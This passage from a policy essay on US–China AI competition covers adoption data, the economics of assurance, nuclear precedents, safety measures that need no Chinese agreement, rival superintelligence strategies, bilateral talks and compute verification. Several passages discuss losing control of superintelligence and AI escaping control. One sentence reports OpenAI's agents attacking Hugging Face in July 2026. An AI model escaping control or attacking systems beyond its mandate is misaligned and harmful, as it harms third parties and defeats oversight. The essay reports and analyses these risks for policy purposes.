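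Microsoft, by contrast, estimates that a smaller share of people use AI in China than in the United States. It bases its estimates on anonymous data from Windows devices, adjusted for other devices and internet access. Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) gives Microsoft's estimates for an earlier period as 26.3% of working-age adults in the United States and 15.4% in China. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) puts the American figure at 31.3% in the first quarter of 2026, which ranked 21st in the world, while China was not in the top 25. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) cautions that Microsoft has limited data on parts of China. Edelman also asked employees about their work, while Microsoft counts everyone aged 15 to 64, so both results could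 be roughly right. Neither measures AI in factory machines, where China is strongest.

Trust in regulators doesn't predict use very well either. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed. Singapore's share, 81%, was the highest figure the report highlights, and Singapore came second in Microsoft's ranking. But Indonesia, at 76%, wasn't in Microsoft's top 25, while the United States was.

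The most useful evidence would compare the same industry under strict and loose assurance rules. Edelman's survey is only a rough substitute, because it measures employees' attitudes to AI at work. In financial services, 43% welcomed AI and 25% rejected it, compared with 28% and 31% in health care and 20% and 35% in transport. Governments regulate all three industries heavily, so employees may welcome or resist AI under strict regulation. The survey doesn't measure how fast banks or hospitals adopted AI, or whether assurance helped. Nguyen's claim that assurance speeds adoption is plausible, particularly for cautious institutional buyers, but nobody has yet demonstrated it for AI.

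### Can cheap Chinese models win anyway?

China's record is an obvious objection to the trust argument. Klaassen and McDonald report that 260 hospitals use DeepSeek's models and that 18 Chinese port terminals are fully automated. The HBS AI Institute's *Future Proof with AI* describes a working paper by Rithmire and Chen on the same strategy of putting AI quickly into factories, robots and logistics. China has done this without waiting for the kind of independent assurance Nguyen wants.

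But counts of hospitals and ports cover only part of Jackson's calculation. They leave out how often the systems fail, what the failures cost, and whether hospital staff use the AI for diagnosis or for filing. Ports are also controlled sites where engineers can keep people away from the machines. Nguyen adds that China's state certification speeds up domestic deployment by giving companies a clear path to approval. That supports his point that clear rules can help adoption, although China's approval process deals more with political content than with reliability.

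Nguyen expects the market abroad to divide. Chinese models would win customers who care mainly about price, while independently tested systems would sell for more in health care, finance and critical infrastructure, where buyers can't justify relying on a Chinese state certificate. There is some evidence that buyers would be reluctant to accept certificates from Beijing. In a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, cited in Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion*, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. But the most popular models don't come from the European Union, so a good reputation for regulation evidently isn't enough to win the market.

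Buyers' behaviour suggests that price and access matter a great deal. A ministry that can't afford an American product won't buy it, however strong its safety case. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* reports that Chinese AI is gaining ground across Africa, led by DeepSeek, and that accessibility influences which AI people adopt. Kahl and Mitre warn that American companies concentrate on wealthy countries while China offers poorer ones subsidised infrastructure and "good enough" systems.

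Even in high-stakes markets, assurance may not favour American models. A German company could build a medical product on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen, test it thoroughly and sell it with excellent evidence of its reliability. Open weights might make this easier, because the company can keep using the version it tested, while an American supplier may alter or withdraw a model that customers access over the internet. Buyers would still have to worry about hidden flaws and legal restrictions on Chinese technology. American testing firms and product makers could profit from high standards even if American model developers gained little.

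### Why companies may supply too little assurance

If assurance brings in customers, companies should be willing to pay for it without being told to. To some extent they do, as Kraprayoon expects when failures would lose them business. But this may not be enough, mainly because other people bear part of the cost of accidents.

The CrowdStrike failure of 2024 shows how this happens, though it didn't involve AI. The security company sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers so badly that staff had to repair them by hand. Airlines and other businesses stopped work. Jackson cites estimates that the failure cost US firms more than $5 billion and businesses worldwide about $13 billion, most of which fell on CrowdStrike's customers and the people who depended on them.

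In a made-up example, a developer could spend $4 million on assurance and prevent accidents costing $10 million, of which it would pay $3 million. The developer would lose $1 million, although society as a whole would gain $6 million. A company that depends on many others has a related problem, because its precautions do little good if a careless supplier can still bring it down. Jackson calls this a weakest-link problem and cites research done after the September 11 attacks, which found that it can discourage everyone from investing in protection.

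Buyers also find it hard to reward careful developers if they can't tell them from careless ones. Nguyen points out that much of the money for independent AI testing comes from a few philanthropists and from the companies whose models are being tested. Public funding for voluntary tests and common standards would help. Liability would make developers pay for the harm they cause others, but courts would have to establish which system caused the damage, and a small company might go bankrupt before paying.

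This is a good economic case for some public intervention, but it doesn't establish an advantage over China. If a rule makes an American developer pay for harms that a Chinese competitor can leave to others, the American product may cost more and lose sales abroad, even if Americans as a whole are better off. Foreigners would also get some of the benefit. On Jackson's figures, more than half the cost of the CrowdStrike failure fell outside the United States. The United States gains most from measures that protect Americans from everyone's faulty systems, including Chinese ones, which is an argument for resilience and for assurance rules that cover imports.

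### Nuclear power as a precedent

Both sides of the AI regulation debate cite nuclear power. Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* reports that Mark Beall, arguing for early federal AI rules before the House Select Committee, said the United States lacks nuclear energy "in large part" because of "regulatory overcorrection". Opponents of AI regulation use the same example to show that safety rules can make a useful technology too expensive to build.

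The usual example is the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor core partly melted. No death has been firmly linked to it, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped granting operating licences for about a year and ordered changes to plants already under construction. Utilities had to redesign and rebuild finished work while paying high interest on their loans. To that extent, Beall is right that an accident can bring expensive regulation.

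But the decline began earlier. American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and only two in 1978. Demand for electricity had slowed after the 1973 oil crisis, and borrowing had become more expensive. Construction costs were already rising, partly because regulators were demanding more and utilities kept building larger plants to different designs. Opponents of regulation can fairly say that rules raised costs before any famous accident, but historians still dispute how much the rules contributed to the decline compared with the other causes.

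Later experience is just as mixed. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia went through a simplified licensing process, yet they opened about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate. Problems with an unfamiliar design and prefabricated parts caused much of the delay. France built dozens of reactors to a few standard designs and eventually got about 70% of its electricity from them. Its regulators were less adversarial than the American ones, but a single state-owned utility also ordered all the plants, so the French case doesn't show how much regulation mattered either.

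Beall's use of the precedent is also weak because nuclear power already had a federal licensing system before Three Mile Island, and that didn't prevent a harsh reaction afterwards. Better use of an earlier warning might have prevented it. In September 1977 a similar valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the crew was also misled by its instruments before recovering. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors urged it to warn other operators, but the warning never reached the crew at Three Mile Island. This supports the kind of incident reporting Nguyen proposes more directly than it supports early regulation in general.

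After the accident, nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants, because they realised that one careless operator could ruin them all. In 1980 American reactors produced less than 60% of the electricity they could have produced running all year at full power. By the early 2000s they produced about 90%. Better management and shorter refuelling stops account for part of the improvement, but many practices that prevent accidents also prevent shutdowns. Reliability made existing plants more profitable, although it didn't make new ones cheap enough to build.

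The most useful lesson for AI is probably that the timing of requirements matters. Changing the requirements for a half-built reactor can cost far more than setting them before construction starts. Developers can usually alter software more cheaply than a utility can replace pipes and concrete, so late changes should cost less in AI. They could still be expensive for a hospital that has retrained its staff and reorganised its wards around a product that regulators later restrict.

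## Which safety measures make sense without China's agreement?

Most of the safety measures under debate in the United States do not require China's cooperation. An AI company that guards its model weights is safer whether or not Chinese companies guard theirs. A one-year halt in training frontier models, however, would outlast the US lead unless China halted too. The table sorts the main proposals by how much they depend on China, assuming a US lead of four to eight months.

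| Measure | Value if China does nothing similar | Effect on the US lead in models |
|---|---|---|
| Better security for model weights | High | Protects it |
| Reporting of serious incidents | High | Almost none |
| Research on assurance | High | Almost none |
| Resilience to AI failures and attacks | High, including against Chinese AI | Almost none |
| Testing frontier models before release | Good for dangers from American models | Days or weeks |
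| Stopping training for a few weeks after a warning sign | Good, if developers use the time | Up to the length of the stop |
| Halting frontier training for a year or more | Doubtful | Uses it up |

Restraint can be unilateral, conditional on the rival's doing the same, or mutual, with both countries agreeing to hold back.

### What the United States can do alone

A thief who copies a model's weights has the finished model at once, so the lead in that model disappears. Security therefore matters as much to people who want to go fast as to people who want time for testing. It makes the lead last longer, though OpenAI complained of delays when it tightened its own controls.

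The most detailed list of such measures is *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which Fist, Khan and colleagues wrote for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. They were responding to *Pacing the Frontier*, a 2026 open letter in which employees of AI companies called on governments to slow, or "pace", frontier AI. They weren't sure that pacing would do more good than harm, so they looked for policies worth having either way. Each policy had to target only development work that could cause serious and irreversible harm, avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, and have few drawbacks if automated AI research proved harmless. It also had to avoid putting careful laboratories and countries at a disadvantage or creating a regulatory system that was easy to misuse.

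Several of the recommendations would help the government see what AI companies are doing. CAISI, the federal testing centre, would get at least $84 million a year, about a thousandth of what Microsoft spent on AI in 2025. It would place staff inside AI companies and could pay for their safety teams' computing power. Congress would require companies to report incidents, protect whistleblowers and publish the principles they train their models to follow. The FRONTIER Act would already make developers report critical incidents within 72 hours, including those involving models used only internally. Covering internal use matters because companies often use unreleased models to automate their own research.

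Fist and colleagues also want companies to publish more about how AI improves, but without a legal requirement. They think leading Chinese companies already know most of the general technical facts, though they accept that some new breakthroughs may need to stay secret. The case for this measure seems less certain than for the others on the list, since even the release of o1 taught competitors something.

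Another recommendation is for the FBI, the CIA and the National Security Agency to run a joint operation to gather intelligence on Chinese AI companies, regulators and chip makers. This would make conditional restraint easier, because Washington might learn that China was close to something dangerous, or was breaking a promise, without sending inspectors. But Beijing might see more spying on its laboratories as preparation for sabotage.

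*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), a RAND paper, proposes a strategy that also requires no agreement with China. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons, whatever course AGI takes, rather than try to win the race to AGI or slow it. The paper draws on the Cold War. Once each superpower had missiles in submarines and hardened silos that could survive an attack, it had less reason to fire first for fear of losing them. Similarly, a country that knew its data centres and armed forces could withstand a surprise would have less reason to panic at news of a Chinese breakthrough.

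The main objection to Rideout is that resilience may be useless against a superintelligence that gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage. Resilience also does little to stop an American system from escaping control, although it could limit the damage. But Rideout would be useful in the many less extreme futures, and the United States could begin it without knowing which future to expect.

### Spending part of the lead

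If pacing becomes necessary, Fist and colleagues want something milder than a halt. CAISI would set a threshold in advance for unacceptable risk from AI systems doing AI research. If a system crossed it, companies would move researchers and computing power from the riskiest work into safety, defence and the spread of existing AI. Frontier progress would slow, but companies would still have products to sell, and the US might gain in everyday use of AI, where China competes hardest.

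In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's head, Amodei, proposed that AI companies bring in outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Bringing in evaluators doesn't require China's agreement, and Anthropic committed to doing so without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment. Industry coordination would use up some of the American lead if it slowed every leading company at once, and global cooperation can't work without China.

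Amodei would accept democracies slowing down without China, but by no more than their lead over it. A cautious government would assume that lead is four months, the low estimate. It could use those months only once unless the country rebuilt its lead. Agreeing on thresholds in advance would settle when to use them.

### Rival plans for superintelligence

Amodei had described a more competitive plan in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). A coalition of democracies, which he called an entente, would secure its chip supply, develop AI quickly and deny chips to its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits with countries that supported it, until China found it better to accept the same bargain than to compete. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he added that withholding chips would give democracies extra time to build powerful AI more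 carefully.

Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Aguirre, called this a suicide race. He argued that nobody knows how to control an AI far more capable than people, so a coalition that built one first would lose control of it too. China's leaders guard their power closely and would have the same reason as American leaders to stop their companies from building one. Each country could therefore demand a quantitative guarantee of control before allowing such a system, as regulators do for aircraft, while still competing on AI tools it can control. The plan could begin without a treaty because each government would be protecting itself.

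Critics replied that some people consider permanent dictatorship much more likely than extinction, and would rather gamble on American AI. Tegmark answered that building AGI without a convincing plan to control it is still irrational for them, because an uncontrolled AI wouldn't preserve democracy either. His answer is persuasive if loss of control is likely, but less so if the chance is a few per cent. The argument also depends on both governments recognising the danger. A government that wrongly believes its own laboratory has solved the control problem will go ahead, and the other will expect it to.

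Mark Beall, the former Pentagon official who told Congress that there were two races, said in a talk that the United States must dominate the economic and military competition without triggering disaster in the race to superintelligence (Beall, 2025, *DoD & AGI Preparedness*). He wanted tighter export controls, faster military adoption of AI and more exports of American AI. But he also wanted alignment research funded on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and a "grand bargain" with China, including an AGI treaty. He said then that China had erased the American lead. The 2026 measurements contradict that, but this doesn't weaken his case for a treaty.

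The two races are hard to separate because they use the same chips and researchers, and often the same models. A company that builds a better coding agent for business has also built a better tool for AI research, and China may see any American advance as part of the race to superintelligence. Beall could answer that governments need only ban systems capable of building their own successors. That would be narrower than a ban on frontier models, but somebody would have to test for this capability inside the laboratories.

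*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on deterrence instead. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They expect rivals to sabotage any country's bid for AI dominance, starting with covert cyberattacks on training and going as far as strikes on data centres. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction. Governments could make this deterrence more stable by explaining how they would escalate and by building data centres away from cities.

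Critics of deterrence by sabotage object that outsiders can't easily tell a dangerous training run from an ordinary one, whereas a missile launch is obvious. A government might act too late, or attack a harmless project and start a war. Supporters reply that the chance of sabotage can be enough to deter a country from spending billions on a project. The threat also works only if data centres remain vulnerable, so a country would have trouble combining it with Frelinger and Mueller's plan to make the AI industry more resilient. Beall called talk of bombing data centres irresponsible and wanted the United States ready to defend against such attacks.

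Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. In November 2026 he wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than they are, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Sabotage could at best delay such a system.

The most restrictive plan is a mutual halt. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a worldwide ban on work towards superintelligence. They suggest requiring international monitoring for anyone who owns more computing power than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024. The limit is so low because future methods might need far less computation than today's.

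Countries might cheat on a treaty halting advanced AI development, or stockpile chips during the halt and race ahead when it ended. Supporters answer that the treaty could also cover chip production, and that even an imperfect halt would give researchers time. A halt by the United States alone would lack the treaty's protections. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, nevertheless wrote in November that Congress must urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and that this "can't wait until 2027".

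### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

US and Chinese officials held AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that people must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi agreed to new talks in Beijing in May 2026. The new talks could be useful even without a treaty. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former officials expect them to give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

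The US and China held the first session of their AI dialogue in September as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The White House calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI.

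The planned US-China channel for AI incidents could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid, Beijing would need a way to learn that it wasn't under attack. The consultant Paul Triolo says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need domestic systems for companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one government alerts the other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. An American reporting law would therefore be useful even without an agreement, and would help the channel work if there is one.

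Even a strict reporting law might not warn Beijing in time. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face on 11–13 July 2026, but OpenAI says it didn't discover until 20 July that they were probably responsible. A 72-hour deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would have given Beijing no warning during the attack. Companies would also need monitoring that quickly detects attacks by their own agents.

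Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying the two agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". VOA reports that no written statement after the talks included this. In its account, China said only that AI should stay under human control and did not mention limits on military systems, according to the Czech outlet Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

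The US-China agreement on military AI leaves open whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike. It may also conflict with the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, which says future wars may require completely autonomous systems. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that neither government had explained how the agreement would work. Without an explanation, it is closer to a statement of intent than a limit.

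After the trip, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, a change from his earlier argument that regulation would help China win the AI race. He gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that the next session of the dialogue was due on 27 November. Earlier that month, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

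Expectations for the US-China AI talks are low. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's limited results might be about as much as current relations allow. Kyle Chan of Brookings says in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Washington also tightened its chip restrictions again three days before the Shenzhen meeting. A US policy that depends on China agreeing to a halt is therefore unlikely to succeed for now, though the talks could still produce an alert system and some shared testing methods.

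### What a mutual limit would have to verify

Each country would want proof that the other was keeping to an agreement. To verify a limit on training, inspectors would need to know how many advanced chips a country had, where they were and what they were being used for.

| What the limit covers | What outsiders can check today | How a country could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales by the few companies that make the best ones | Smuggling, or secret production at home |
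| Data centres | Large buildings, cooling equipment and power lines in satellite images | Using many small or disguised sites |
| Large training runs | Power use, which gives hints, and companies' own reports | Splitting up a run or passing it off as ordinary use |
| Better methods and copied models | Almost nothing without spies or informants | Keeping them secret |

The largest training runs are hard to hide. Reaching Aguirre's cap of 10^27 operations in 100 days would take about 290,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each of which performs up to about 10^15 operations a second and might average 40% of that in training. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment, they would draw about 400 megawatts, as much as a medium-sized power station produces. But if the work were spread over 50 sites, each would need only about 8 megawatts, and newer chips would need less power. Better training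 methods would also let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations, so the cap would have to fall over time.

Knowing where the chips are doesn't show how they are being used. Fist and colleagues describe several possible ways to check. Chips could securely report facts about the code they run, and some already have basic features for this. Meters could record a data centre's power use, which varies with the kind of work. An AI system that both countries trusted could inspect confidential records and reveal only whether the operator had broken the rules.

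Inspectors could also make spot checks, for example by repeating randomly chosen pieces of a computation and comparing the results with the operator's records. If they checked 1% of all pieces, they would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of catching an operator that broke the rules in 300 pieces, and about a 26% chance if it broke them in 30. This assumes that the checks never miss a violation and that inspectors know about every data centre.

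None of these technologies is mature, and by some optimistic counts barely 50 people worldwide are working on them. Fist and colleagues want CAISI and industry to lead a consortium that would fund prototypes, test them on real hardware and help build data centres suited to inspection. The United States can start this research without China, but China would have to trust the results. China is unlikely to accept a chip that reports on its owner if only American engineers have examined the design.

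### What Cold War arms control teaches

Fist and colleagues cite nuclear arms control as evidence that countries often won't sign an agreement unless they can verify it. The history mostly supports them. In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear tests without a treaty, and the Soviet Union resumed them in 1961. The 1963 test ban left out underground tests because the two superpowers couldn't agree on inspections. In 1972 they limited missile launchers, which satellites could count, but didn't limit the number of warheads on each missile, and both added more. Counting chips would leave a similar gap, because developers could keep improving their methods.

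Nuclear inspections later became much more intrusive. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. By then they had spent decades learning to verify arms limits, whereas hardly anyone has tried to verify limits on AI. Missiles also have no civilian use, while hospitals and banks use the same chips that train frontier models. A few hidden missiles would hardly have changed the nuclear balance, but one hidden training run could matter a great deal if AI gives its owner a decisive advantage.

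Countries have sometimes limited their weapons without verifying that rivals did the same. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, before any treaty required it. The Soviet Union signed a ban without inspections in 1972 and secretly expanded its own programme. Nixon's decision was still an acceptable risk, because the United States didn't need biological weapons to deter an attack. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that he would withdraw most of America's short-range nuclear weapons from service abroad and at sea, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. Neither waited for a treaty or inspections, but both still had thousands of long-range nuclear weapons, so neither risked much if the other cheated.
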